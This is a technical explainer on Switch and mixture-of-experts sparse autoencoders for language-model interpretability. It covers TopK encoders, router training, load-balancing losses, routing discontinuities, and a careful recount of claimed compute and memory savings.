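# Routed and mixture-of-experts encoders for sparse autoencoders

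## What a sparse autoencoder computes and why wide ones are expensive

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model, to break those states into parts a person can understand. It learns a dictionary of directions and approximates each internal state by adding up a few of them. Some dictionaries now have millions of entries, and an ordinary SAE compares every internal state with every entry, although it then uses only a few dozen. Routed or mixture-of-experts designs divide the dictionary among several smaller SAEs, called experts, and compare each state only with the entries of one or a few experts.

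### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each one through a stack of layers. At any layer, each token has an activation, a vector of d numbers, which is the input to the autoencoder. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used to test much of this work, has d = 768.

The individual numbers in an activation rarely mean much, so researchers try to find features, which are properties of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is in French". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) treats each feature as a direction in the space of activations. If two features with directions $W_1$ and $W_2$ are present with strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$, the activation contains $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2$.

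In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly, but not exactly, at right angles to one another. A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at exact right angles, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit grows exponentially with d. Because these directions overlap a little, a readout along one also picks up traces of any other features that are present, which is called interference. If features are rare, few are present at once, and the network can filter out the traces.

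Elhage and colleagues observed superposition in tiny networks that had to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were present all the time, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, in a pentagon. They said they did not know how far this carries over to real networks, but superposition is the working assumption behind sparse autoencoders, and it explains why the dictionaries are so wide. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that older methods such as principal component analysis return at most d directions, which is too few to give every feature its own.

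An SAE's dictionary has M entries, with M much larger than d. The researcher chooses M, so a large M does not show that the model has M features. The entries are therefore called latents rather than features. Several latents may overlap or split one feature between them.

Nobody knows how large M should be. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations and found that larger language models need more latents to reach the same reconstruction error. In the same year, Anthropic trained one with 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet. Only about 12 million of them ever became active, but the team still thought that orders of magnitude more features remained to be found.

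### The TopK autoencoder

The routed designs start from the TopK SAE, which Gao and colleagues adapted from a 2013 idea of Makhzani and Frey. For an activation x it computes

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}))$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{pre}$$

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts $b_{pre}$, a learned offset of d numbers, from the input and multiplies the result by $W_{enc}$, a matrix with M rows. Each row is the encoder vector of one latent, and its dot product with the shifted input is that latent's score. The multiplication therefore computes M scores. TopK then keeps the k highest scores and sets the other M − k to zero.

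The second line is the decoder. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is the decoder vector of one latent. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is the sum of the k surviving decoder vectors, each multiplied by its score, with the offset added back. Training adjusts both matrices and the offset to reduce the squared error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$.

The usual name for this design among people who compare it with routed ones is a dense SAE. (Slightly confusing, since the code z is almost entirely zeros. What is dense is the encoder, which scores all M latents for every activation.)

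Earlier SAEs used the ReLU function, which keeps every positive score, and added a penalty on the sum of the latents' values. The penalty limits the number of active latents only indirectly, and it also shrinks the values of those that stay active. TopK needs no such penalty because the researcher sets the number of active latents, k, directly.

### Measuring a reconstruction

Mean squared error is the average of $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$ over many activations. It depends on the scale of the activations, so Gao and colleagues divide it by the error of always predicting the mean activation. One minus that ratio is the explained variance, the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction accounts for. L0 is the average number of active latents per activation, which is k for a TopK SAE. Error and L0 should be read together because allowing more active latents can lower the error.

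Loss recovered measures something else: how well the language model still predicts text when the reconstruction takes the place of the real activation.

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{zero} - L_{SAE}}{L_{zero} - L_{model}}$$

Here $L_{model}$ is the model's ordinary prediction loss, $L_{SAE}$ is its loss when reconstructions replace the activations, and $L_{zero}$ is its loss when zeros replace them. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one that does no better than zeros scores 0.

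This metric makes reconstructions look better than they are, because setting activations to zero damages a language model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well. The 16-million-latent autoencoder scored 98.2%, yet GPT-4 with those reconstructions in place predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Small differences near the top of the scale can therefore matter a good deal. Some researchers use the mean activation instead of zeros, and Shi and colleagues warn that scores on the two scales are not comparable.

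Explained variance can also mislead, because a direction with high variance may have little effect on the language model's output. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Braun and colleagues in which an ordinary SAE used 593 latents on a cluster around one high-variance direction. Scrambling that direction after the first token barely changed the model's output. An SAE that Braun's group trained partly on the model's output used two latents there.

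A good reconstruction also doesn't prove that the dictionary holds the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues, also in that survey, built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions. Two popular SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but came close to only 3 of those directions, while TopK recovered 99.9% of them in the same setting. Gao and colleagues describe the limiting case, in which an infinitely wide dictionary with k = 1 could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a latent for every possible activation, but we would learn nothing from it. Routed dictionaries can hold many more latents for the same arithmetic, so we should expect some fall in error from the extra latents alone.

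### Where the arithmetic goes

*Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) breaks a training step into six computations. Two run forward, from activation to code and from code to reconstruction. The other four work backward from the error to calculate how the weights should change.

Their main setting on GPT-2 small has d = 768 and M = 24,576, which is 32 times d. Scoring every latent takes 24,576 × 768 multiplications, or about 18.9 million, for each activation. A naive implementation treats zeros like any other number, so each of the six computations takes the same number of multiplications. But with k = 64, only 64 latents are nonzero, and adding up their decoder vectors takes 64 × 768 multiplications, or about 49,000. The table gives the count for each computation, assuming a batch of 8,192 activations.

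| Computation | What it produces | Multiplications per activation, naive | Skipping the zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder forward pass | Scores of all latents | 18.9 million | 18.9 million |
| Decoder forward pass | The reconstruction | 18.9 million | 49,000 |
| Decoder gradient | Changes to the decoder vectors | 18.9 million | 49,000 |
| Latent gradient | Effect of each latent's value on the error | 18.9 million | 49,000 |
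| Encoder gradient | Changes to the encoder vectors | 18.9 million | 49,000 |
| Pre-bias gradient | Change to the offset $b_{pre}$ | 18.9 million | 2,300 |

Skipping the zeros takes special software, because GPUs and their standard libraries work best with full matrices. Gao and colleagues wrote two kernels (low-level GPU routines) to do it. One multiplies a full matrix by a mostly empty one, and it handles the decoder's forward pass and the gradients of both matrices. The other computes the product of two full matrices only at chosen positions, which suits the latent gradient because only the k active latents need a gradient. For the offset, they summed the gradients over the whole batch before multiplying by the encoder matrix, so they did that multiplication once instead of 8,192 times.

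The total in the table falls from about 113 million multiplications to 19 million, close to the sixfold saving that Gao and colleagues give as the theoretical limit. The encoder's forward pass accounts for 99% of the remaining multiplications. Its share of real running time is smaller, presumably because sparse operations spend more of their time fetching data. Gao and colleagues report only that the forward pass takes "much of the compute". *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025) used modified versions of the same kernels for its training runs.

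The encoder can't simply skip the zeros too, because its forward pass determines where they are. Any latent might have a top-64 score, and the sure way to rule it out is to compute the score. A TopK SAE therefore computes scores for all 24,576 latents, then discards 24,512 of them by setting those latents to zero.

The waste grows with the dictionary. At 16 million latents, with d and k as before, scoring takes about 12.3 billion multiplications per activation, while decoding still takes 49,000. (OpenAI has not published the width of GPT-4's activations. It is almost certainly larger than 768, and a larger d raises both numbers in proportion.)

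Memory use also grows with the number of latents, because the GPU has to hold every score until the selection is over. With 16 million latents, a batch of 8,192 activations produces about 131 billion scores. At two bytes each, they take up 262 gigabytes, more than three times the memory of an 80-gigabyte H100 GPU, before counting the dictionary itself. Gao and colleagues split their largest autoencoder 512 ways, which required an extra round of communication to find the overall top k latents.

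Wider dictionaries also need more data. In the GPT-4 experiments, the number of tokens needed to reach convergence grew roughly as $M^{0.65}$. Since the compute needed to score one activation grows in proportion to $M$, the compute needed to train to convergence should grow roughly as $M^{1.65}$, so doubling the dictionary about triples it. Gao and colleagues did not have enough compute to train the 16-million-latent autoencoder to convergence. Training many smaller dictionaries also takes a lot of compute. Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of more than 400 SAEs, used over 20% as much compute as training GPT-3.

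### Conditional computation

Designers of neural networks had already faced a version of this problem. A larger network can store more knowledge, but a standard design uses every parameter to process every input, so a larger network also needs more computation. Conditional computation avoids this by running only part of the network, chosen according to the input.

The architecture most often used for this, the mixture of experts, predates this use. In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991) trained a system of several small networks, each of which learned to handle a subset of the training cases. On a vowel-recognition task, the procedure divided the work into pieces that very simple networks could solve. But it did not save computation. As Li (2026) explains in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, all the experts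 usually ran on every input, so adding experts added computation.

The saving came with Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*. Their layer has n experts $E_1, \dots, E_n$ and a gating network G, and its output is

$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{n} G(x)_i\,E_i(x)$$

The gate multiplies each expert's output and is exactly zero for all but a few experts, so the model doesn't have to compute the rest. In one series of language models, each input used 4 experts regardless of the total number. The version with 4,096 experts had 24% lower perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) than models that used about the same amount of computation but lacked the extra capacity. Shazeer and colleagues also explained why the gate should switch large blocks on or off. GPUs are much faster at arithmetic than at branching, so deciding separately about every neuron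 could easily take more time than it saves.

Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, found that a gate can learn to route even when it sends each token to a single expert. Earlier researchers had thought it would need at least two experts per input, so that it had something to compare. Adding experts to a Switch layer adds parameters while the arithmetic per token stays about the same, and Fedus et al. scaled the design up to models with a trillion parameters.

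An SAE's encoder looks like a good candidate for the same treatment, because almost all of its latents are zero for any given activation. Most of the scoring is unnecessary if a small computation can predict where the useful latents are. Gao and colleagues listed the combination as a future direction, and later in 2024 Mudide and colleagues built it as the Switch SAE. They grouped the latents into blocks, used a small router to pick one block for each activation, and scored only the latents in that block. However, the k best latents in one block may not be the k best in the whole dictionary.

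## How a Switch sparse autoencoder routes, reconstructs and trains

In the Switch SAE of Mudide and colleagues, the N experts are TopK SAEs of equal size, all with the same k. For example, with M = 24,576 and N = 16, each expert has 1,536 latents. The router is a matrix with one row of d numbers per expert, and it accounts for only 0.002% to 0.3% of all parameters in their experiments.

### From activation to reconstruction

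The router subtracts a learned offset, $b_{router}$, from the activation x and computes one dot product per expert. These N numbers are the logits. A softmax (exponentiate each one, then divide by the total) turns them into probabilities:

$$p(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_{router}(x - b_{router}))$$

The activation goes to the expert with the highest probability, $i^*$. An expert i that receives an input v returns

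$$E_i(v) = W_i^{dec}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_i^{enc}\,v)$$

and the reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = p_{i^*}(x)\,E_{i^*}(x - b_{pre}) + b_{pre}$$

Apart from the factor $p_{i^*}$, this is an ordinary TopK SAE with a smaller dictionary. All the experts share the offset $b_{pre}$, which is separate from the router's.

Only the direction of $x - b_{router}$ affects the choice of expert. Doubling the vector's length doubles every logit, which preserves their order but widens the gaps between them, so the chosen expert's probability rises.

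A toy example has d = 2, k = 1, and two experts with three latents each. Both offsets are (1, 1), so subtracting either from the activation (4, 5) gives (3, 4). The router's rows are (0.4, 0.1) and (0.2, −0.1), which give logits of 1.6 and 0.2 and probabilities of 0.802 and 0.198. The activation therefore goes to expert 1.

| Latent in expert 1 | Encoder vector | Score | After TopK | Decoder vector |
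|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.75, 1) | 6.25 | 6.25 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| B | (1.25, 0) | 3.75 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| C | (0, 1.25) | 5 | 0 | (0, 1) |

The expert keeps latent A and returns 6.25 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.75, 5). Multiplying by 0.802 gives (3.01, 4.01), and adding the offset back gives (4.01, 5.01), very close to the original (4, 5). The model never computes the three latents of expert 2, even if one of them would have fitted better.

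### Why the output includes the probability

Multiplying by p looks like a nuisance, since it only shrinks the output. Its purpose is to train the router.

Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how a slight change in it would affect the error. A slight change in a router weight almost never changes which expert comes first, so the derivative of the choice is zero nearly everywhere. Where the choice does change, the output jumps and has no derivative. Some researchers avoided this difficulty by treating the choice as a bandit problem (a choice between options with unknown payoffs) and training the router with reinforcement learning. The Switch SAE uses a simpler method, which *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (2022) credits to Shazeer's group. It multiplies the chosen expert's output by the probability of choosing that expert. This probability varies smoothly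 with the router's weights, so the error does too.

Write E for the chosen expert's output, $r = x - \hat{x}$ for the part of the activation that the reconstruction misses, and $h_j$ for the logit of expert j. Then

$$\frac{\partial \|r\|^2}{\partial p_{i^*}} = -2\,r \cdot E$$

$$\frac{\partial p_{i^*}}{\partial h_j} = \begin{cases} p_{i^*}(1 - p_{i^*}) & j = i^* \\ -p_{i^*}\,p_j & j \neq i^* \end{cases}$$

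If $r \cdot E$ is positive, a little more of E would have reduced the error, so a training step raises the chosen expert's logit and lowers the others. If it is negative, the step goes the other way. For a given E, the error is smallest when

$$p_{i^*} = \frac{E \cdot (x - b_{pre})}{\|E\|^2}$$

This value is low when the expert's output points in a poor direction, so the router gets some information about reconstruction quality. Its confidence rises when the chosen expert reconstructs an activation well and falls when the reconstruction is bad.

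Suppose the encoder vectors in the toy case had length 1, like the decoder vectors. Latent A's score would be 5, the reconstruction would fall short at (3.41, 4.21), and the squared error would be 0.98. The derivative of this error would be about −1.6 with respect to expert 1's logit and +1.6 with respect to expert 2's. The next training step would therefore shift the routing further towards expert 1, even though the calculation doesn't use the output expert 2 would have produced.

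*ProbMoE* (Zhao, Shao and colleagues, 2026) splits the router's gradient into two terms, one for the weights on the selected experts and one for the selection itself. Standard training drops the second term, so the router learns little about alternative selections, which can entrench its existing choices.

The router's training also depends on p being the probability among all N experts. A common gate in language models instead rescales the selected experts' weights to add up to 1. According to the formulas in *Router Drift Control* (2026), the gradient for a selected expert's logit then depends on the difference between that expert's output and the combined output. With only one selected expert, the two outputs are the same and the difference is zero, so a Switch SAE with rescaled weights would learn nothing about routing from its reconstruction error.

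### Router confidence and the size of latents

The equations imply, though this is an inference and not a measured result, that the latents must take larger values to make up for the shrinkage caused by p. The decoder cannot make up for it because Mudide and colleagues keep every decoder vector at length 1. At p = 0.8 the latents need to be 1.25 times as large as they would be without p, and at p = 0.5 twice as large. The encoder vectors in the table already include the factor of 1.25.

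However, an encoder vector has a fixed length, while p changes from one activation to the next. If the toy activation moves twice as far from the offset, to (7, 9), the logits double, p rises from 0.802 to 0.943, latent A's score doubles to 12.5, and the reconstruction overshoots by 18%. The encoder can therefore be right only for a typical value of p. Training could reduce the problem by pushing p close to 1 almost everywhere, but not where two experts are nearly tied, because neither can then have a probability much above one half.

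A latent's contribution to the reconstruction is its raw value times p. Ranking texts by the raw value could therefore give a different order from ranking them by the contribution.

### Keeping the experts busy

Reconstruction error alone does not force the router to use all its experts, and a feedback loop pushes it toward using only a few. If the router starts with nearly uniform probabilities, p is near 1/N, or about 0.06 with 16 experts. This makes nearly every output much too short, so the gradient raises the logit of whichever expert the router picked. That expert then receives more activations and improves on them. The others get no gradient from those activations, and Li notes that unpopular experts may go untrained for a long time. In the extreme case, the router collapses and sends almost everything to a few experts, wasting the rest of the dictionary.

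Uneven loads are also hard to run efficiently on hardware. Fedus and colleagues capped the number of tokens each expert could process per batch, and tokens over the cap skipped the layer. A language model can still work under this rule because the residual connection carries skipped tokens to the next layer. An autoencoder with the same rule would return only $b_{pre}$ for those tokens.

Mudide and colleagues therefore take over the load-balancing loss from the Switch Transformer:

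$$L_{aux} = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\,P_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the fraction of the batch's activations that go to expert i, and $P_i$ is the average probability that the router gives expert i over the batch. For two experts with f = (0.75, 0.25) and P = (0.7, 0.3), the loss is 2 × (0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3) = 1.2. An even split gives 2 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 1.0, and complete collapse onto one expert gives 2. The factor N keeps the value for an even split at 1 for any number of experts.

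The fractions $f_i$ are counts, so they have no useful derivative, and the gradient passes only through $P_i$. The derivative with respect to $P_i$ is $N f_i$, which is 1.5 for the busy expert and 0.5 for the quiet one. Training therefore moves probability from the busy expert to the quiet one until some activations near the boundary are routed to the quiet one. Once the counts are even, all the derivatives are equal, and because the probabilities must sum to 1, shifting probability between experts no longer changes the balancing loss.

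A uniform distribution does not always minimise this loss, although Fedus and colleagues wrote that it does and Mudide's group repeated the claim. Zhou Lu and Wenhan Xia gave a counterexample with two experts and three tokens in Princeton seminar slides on the paper by Fedus and colleagues. Two tokens have probabilities (0.51, 0.49) and the third has (0, 1). Expert 1 wins two of the three tokens, so f = (0.67, 0.33), but P = (0.34, 0.66), and the loss is about 0.89, lower than for an even split. A router can therefore reduce the loss below that of an even split when one expert wins many activations narrowly and another wins a few decisively. The loss is still useful because its gradient pushes against the busier expert, but a low value does not prove balance, so it is safer to check how many activations each expert receives.

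The total loss is

$$L = L_{recon} + \alpha \cdot d \cdot L_{aux}$$

where $L_{recon}$ is the squared reconstruction error. The factor d is presumably there because that error is a sum over d numbers and so tends to grow with d. With d = 768 and α = 3, the 75–25 split above would cost 3 × 768 × 0.2, or about 461, more than an even one.

Mudide and colleagues tried values of α from 0.001 to 100. The best was 3, but results were not very sensitive to the choice. Fedus and colleagues used 0.01, but they added the term to a language model's prediction loss, so the two values are not comparable. In the forum post that preceded the paper, Mudide and colleagues said they added the balancing term to lower overhead, and reported that it also improved reconstruction. The improvement would make sense if part of the dictionary is wasted without the term.

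### Training settings

The main experiments used activations from layer 8 of GPT-2 small on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. Training used the Adam optimiser and ran for 100,000 steps of 8,192 activations each, about 820 million in all. The router and the experts trained together from the start.

Each latent's encoder vector starts parallel to its decoder vector, so at first the latent detects roughly the direction it writes. Both offsets start at the geometric median of a batch of activations (the point with the smallest total distance to all of them) and then train separately. Mudide and colleagues rescaled each decoder vector to length 1 after every step. They also removed the part of its gradient parallel to the vector, since that part would only change the length, and the rescaling would undo the change.

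The learning rate was proportional to $1/\sqrt{M}$, as in Gao and colleagues' rule, so a dictionary four times as wide trains at half the rate. It fell linearly over the last 20% of training.

Mudide and colleagues did not include a remedy for dead latents, which are latents that never become active. A latent that never reaches the top k gets no gradient, so training does not update it. With routing, a latent can also die because the router stops choosing its expert. SAE researchers had three common fixes for dead latents. Neuron resampling resets them during training, "ghost grads" give them an artificial gradient, and the AuxK loss of Gao and colleagues trains them to reconstruct the error left by the live latents. Mudide and colleagues thought dead latents might become a problem on larger language models, and suggested a modified AuxK loss for that case.

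### Where the design breaks down

The balancing term does not guarantee that a routed SAE trains well. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Redundancy*, describe "activation collapse", in which varied inputs keep activating the same few experts and latents. Even if the experts are balanced, the same few latents could account for most of the activations within each one. Xu and colleagues also saw high error and unstable training when they ran their own design with a single active expert on the same layer of GPT-2. Mudide's group trained models with one active expert out of 2 to 128, so the instability may depend on details of Xu and colleagues' design.

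Some instability in routed models is numerical. A Switch Transformer diverged when Fedus and colleagues trained it entirely in a 16-bit number format, but it trained normally, with almost no loss of speed, once they did the router's calculations in 32 bits. Another approach is to pick experts at random during training, with probabilities that depend on the router's scores, so that experts that score just below the top also get some training. Zhao and colleagues tested this on language models, not on SAEs.

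Two nearly identical inputs on opposite sides of a boundary between experts have no active latents in common. This is a separate problem, and better training doesn't remove it. In the toy case, the two logits tie where the shifted coordinates sum to zero, so the point (3, −2.9) goes to expert 1 and (3, −3.1) goes to expert 2.

A dense TopK SAE also has jumps. When a latent falls from rank k to rank k + 1, its value drops straight to zero, but one other latent replaces it and the remaining k − 1 stay active. In a Switch SAE, moving from one expert to another replaces all k at once. A small rewording could therefore turn off a latent that tracks some property of a text, even though the text still has that property. This is a serious drawback for anyone monitoring a particular latent, unless the neighbouring expert has a latent for the same property.

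Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, analyzed the geometry of routing boundaries for routers in general. The boundaries have no volume, but the regions close to them do, and nearly all of that volume lies near ties between two experts. Their upper bound on the volume grows with the number of pairs that can tie, which is 120 for 16 experts and 8,128 for 128. They also proved that an input that drifts at random will eventually cross a boundary. These results concern volume in the space of possible inputs, and real activations could cluster far from the boundaries or close to them.

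The Switch SAE's output jumps when the router changes from one expert to another. At that boundary, the two leading experts have equal probabilities, somewhere between 1/N and one half, so neither expert's weight fades to zero before the switch. Researchers have found ways to smooth this kind of jump in language models. *ReMoE* (2024) replaces the router's TopK with a ReLU, so that an expert's weight passes through zero as the expert switches on or off. Tran Huu and colleagues blend in the experts that narrowly missed selection, which requires running extra experts for inputs near a boundary.

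Finally, the experts can become too small. The table shows the dictionary of 24,576 latents split into smaller and smaller experts at k = 128, the highest value that Mudide and colleagues tested.

| Experts | Latents per expert | Share of the expert's latents that TopK keeps | Average activations per expert in each training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (dense SAE) | 24,576 | 0.5% | 8,192 |
| 16 | 1,536 | 8% | 512 |
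| 32 | 768 | 17% | 256 |
| 64 | 384 | 33% | 128 |
| 128 | 192 | 67% | 64 |

In the last row, TopK drops only 64 of 192 latents, and Mudide and colleagues called TopK "effectively irrelevant" there. If the implementation also sets negative scores to zero, there may be fewer than 128 positive scores, and then TopK removes nothing. The code is still sparse compared with the whole dictionary, but within an expert the average latent is active for up to two thirds of the activations routed to that expert. A researcher who sees that such a latent is active learns little beyond which expert the router picked.

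An expert this small also cannot represent most of the activation space, because its 192 decoder vectors span at most 192 of GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions. Any part of the shifted activation outside that subspace is lost, whatever values the latents take, so the expert reconstructs well only if the router sends it activations that lie close to the subspace. Each expert also trains on less data, about 6.4 million of the 820 million activations if the router splits them evenly among the 128 experts.

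## How much compute routing saves, in operations and in training time

Routing can reduce the compute needed for a dictionary of a given size, or allow a larger dictionary for the same compute. Mudide and colleagues tested both. In a width-matched comparison, the Switch SAE and the dense SAE have the same total number of latents, so the Switch SAE does less arithmetic per activation. These runs split 24,576 latents among 16, 32, 64 or 128 experts. In a FLOP-matched comparison, both SAEs use about the same number of floating-point operations (FLOPs, single multiplications or additions) per activation. Each expert is as large as the whole dense SAE, so a Switch SAE with 8 experts has 8 times as many latents.

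### The published count

For a training step on a batch of D activations, the 2024 paper on Switch SAEs puts the number of operations at

$$\text{TopK SAE:}\quad 6 \cdot 2Md \cdot D$$

$$\text{Switch SAE:}\quad 6 \cdot \left(dN + \frac{2Md}{N}\right) \cdot D$$

The encoder and decoder together have 2Md weights, and the router has dN. The factor of 6 is a common rule of thumb for training neural networks. Each weight is used in three matrix multiplications, one in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, and each of these requires one multiplication and one addition per weight.

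With M = 24,576 and d = 768, the first formula gives 226 million operations per activation. The second gives 14.2 million for 16 experts and 2.4 million for 128.

The paper's main efficiency claim is that a Switch SAE reaches the same reconstruction error as a TopK SAE with roughly a tenth of the compute. In an earlier forum post from July 2024, Mudide and colleagues reported up to 128 times fewer operations per activation, with mostly lower error than the older ReLU design but not lower error than a TopK SAE of the same width. They also pointed out that the GPU needs to store only M/N scores per activation instead of M.

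The figure of 128 is the number of experts, and it ignores the router's operations. Mudide and colleagues described this as an approximation that improves as M grows. It isn't very good at M = 24,576. With 128 experts, the router accounts for a quarter of the Switch SAE's operations, so the paper's formula gives a 96-fold saving.

### Recounting with a sparse decoder

The formula also counts every decoder weight for every activation, although the sparse kernels of Gao and colleagues had already removed nearly all of that computation from the dense SAE. It therefore compares the Switch SAE with an unnecessarily slow baseline. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) more realistically counts only kd multiplications for a TopK SAE's decoder.

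The same count works for a Switch SAE with 128 experts and k = 64. The figures from here to the end of this subsection are new calculations from the published dimensions, not results that Mudide and colleagues reported. One forward pass takes 294,912 multiplications: 98,304 for the router, 147,456 for the chosen expert's encoder and 49,152 for the decoder. The dense SAE takes 18,923,520. Routing therefore reduces the number of multiplications by a factor of about 64, half the advertised figure.

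Routing saves an even smaller share of the compute in a full training step. If the routed and unrouted encoders both use sparse kernels, routing doesn't reduce the work of running the decoder or computing gradients for the k active latents. The router also needs about twice as much compute in training as in a forward pass, because every expert's logit gets a gradient, so computing the router's weight gradient takes another dN multiplications.

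| Experts | Saving by the published formula | Saving in one forward pass, sparse decoder | Saving in a training step, sparse kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15.9× | 15.2× | 13.6× |
| 32 | 31.3× | 28.5× | 22.8× |
| 64 | 59.1× | 48.1× | 32.2× |
| 128 | 96.0× | 64.2× | 35.1× |

The correction hardly matters with 16 experts but matters a lot with 128, so the tenfold claim could well still hold if the experts are few and large. Doubling the number of experts from 64 to 128 halves the size of each expert and improves the training saving by only 9%.

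There is a limit to what a single router can save. Finding the right latents takes N dot products in the router and M/N in the chosen expert, so the number to minimise is

$$\frac{M}{N} + N$$

Scoring takes $N + M/N$ dot products, $N$ for the router and $M/N$ for the expert. The derivative with respect to $N$ is $1 - M/N^2$, which is zero at $N = \sqrt{M}$. The router and the expert then compute $\sqrt{M}$ dot products each, compared with $M$ for a dense encoder, so routing reduces the scoring work by at most a factor of $\sqrt{M}/2$.

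For M = 24,576, the best number of experts is about 157, which reduces compute by a factor of 78, or 65 once the decoder is included. The 128-expert model is already close to that limit. With 256 experts, the saving in the forward pass would fall to a factor of 59, because the router would use more compute than the expert.

Routing saves more compute in wider dictionaries. With 16 million latents, the best split is 4,000 experts of 4,000 latents each, which cuts the compute for scoring by a factor of about 2,000. That compute still grows with the square root of the dictionary's width. Avoiding square-root growth requires more than one level of routing, and Mudide and colleagues suggested hierarchical routers as future work.

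The router can also make supposedly FLOP-matched comparisons unequal. Xu and colleagues compared a TopK SAE of 768 latents with routed dictionaries of 24,576 latents, of which each activation used 768. The encoders therefore use equal compute, but the router adds 4% to the scoring compute of a Switch SAE with 32 experts, and 33% to that of Xu and colleagues' own design with 256 small experts, 8 of them active.

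### Memory

The saving in stored scores (usually called pre-activations) needs no correction. For a batch of 8,192 activations and 24,576 latents, a dense SAE produces 403 megabytes of scores at two bytes each, and a Switch SAE with 128 experts produces about 3 megabytes. This reduction is useful because Gao and colleagues found that the scores took up much of the memory in their optimised training code.

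But routing does not reduce the number of weights. A dictionary of 16 million latents with d = 768 has about 25 billion weights in its encoder and decoder. The Adam optimiser keeps two running averages for each weight, so in 32-bit numbers each weight needs 16 bytes (four for its value, four for its gradient and eight for the averages), or 393 gigabytes in total. Splitting the dictionary into 4,000 experts would cut the memory for the scores from 262 gigabytes to 65 megabytes, but training would still need at least five 80-gigabyte GPUs, or slower memory outside the GPUs.

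In the FLOP-matched setting, the stored scores take the same amount of memory, but the memory for weights grows in proportion to the number of experts. With 8 experts of 24,576 latents each, the weights, gradients and optimizer averages take about 4.8 gigabytes, compared with 0.6 for a single expert. A modern GPU can hold that easily, but it could not hold 8 experts with millions of latents each.

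### Reaching the same error in fewer steps

In the FLOP-matched runs, Switch SAEs with 2, 4 and 8 experts all needed fewer than 20,000 training steps to match the error that the TopK SAE reached after 100,000. Mudide and colleagues describe this as a fivefold gain in sample efficiency, since each step uses a fresh batch of activations. If anything, the comparison understates the Switch SAE's advantage, because the TopK run had completed its final learning-rate decay, which usually lowers the error, while the Switch runs were only a fifth of the way through their schedules.

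However, the Switch SAEs had 2 to 8 times as many latents, which by itself makes a low error easier to reach. For this reason, Gao and colleagues call training to the lowest error for a given compute budget "arguably unprincipled" for autoencoders, whose users want the latents, not the reconstructions. The same objection applies to the claim about a tenth of the compute.

An SAE can also reach a low error well before its latents have settled. After 20,000 steps, each expert in an 8-expert model has seen about 20 million activations, while the dense SAE has seen 820 million by the end of its run. Wider dictionaries need more tokens to converge. On GPT-2 small, the number of tokens grows roughly in proportion to $M^{0.6}$. If routed dictionaries follow the same rule, one with 8 times as many latents needs about 3.5 times as many tokens. A researcher who wants fully trained latents might then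 have to train the Switch SAE for longer than the dense one, even though its error falls below the dense one's early on.

The FLOP-matched advantage may also depend on expert size. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, the Switch SAE with 32 experts did not beat the TopK SAE, despite having 32 times as many latents. Each expert had 768 latents, compared with 24,576 in the runs by Mudide's group.

### The code behind the FLOP curves

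The forum post's conclusion restates a fivefold gain in sample efficiency as Switch SAEs "train 5x faster". This is true if speed is measured in training steps, but the post doesn't report training times.

A commenter on the post noticed that the released code seemed to score the latents of all the experts for every activation, then mask out those the router had not chosen. Such code saves no arithmetic, and with 24,576 latents it does slightly more work than a dense SAE because it also runs the router. The operation counts in the published curves therefore come from a formula for an implementation that skips the other experts, which is why the commenter called the scaling claim misleading.

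A properly routed implementation would produce the same reconstruction errors, apart from rounding, because masking an expert's output gives the same reconstruction and gradients as never computing it. The commenter agreed that the empirical results should hold up for such an implementation.

But the "5x faster" claim does depend on it. In the FLOP-matched setting, masked code with 8 experts does about 8 times the dense SAE's encoder arithmetic in each step. It takes a fifth as many steps, so its total is about 1.6 times the dense SAE's. With 2 experts and the same reduction in steps, the total would be about 0.4 times the dense SAE's, so that model could save arithmetic even with masking.

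The commenter also asked whether the Switch SAE trained faster in real time. Mudide and colleagues gave no timing for it in their reply. They said that among TopK SAEs small enough for a single GPU, wider ones took substantially longer to train, which suggested that the encoder's forward pass was a major bottleneck. They also mentioned the memory savings and ongoing work on placing experts on separate GPUs, which they hoped would shorten training substantially.

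There is good evidence that wide dense dictionaries take much longer to train. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports training times on one H100 GPU for an ordinary SAE and an "expanded" one in four settings. The expanded SAE took between 5 and 11 times as long, and in one setting training time rose from about 11 hours to 60. It is unclear whether routing recovers that time, because as of December 2026 there seems to be no published timing of a Switch SAE against a dense SAE on the same hardware.

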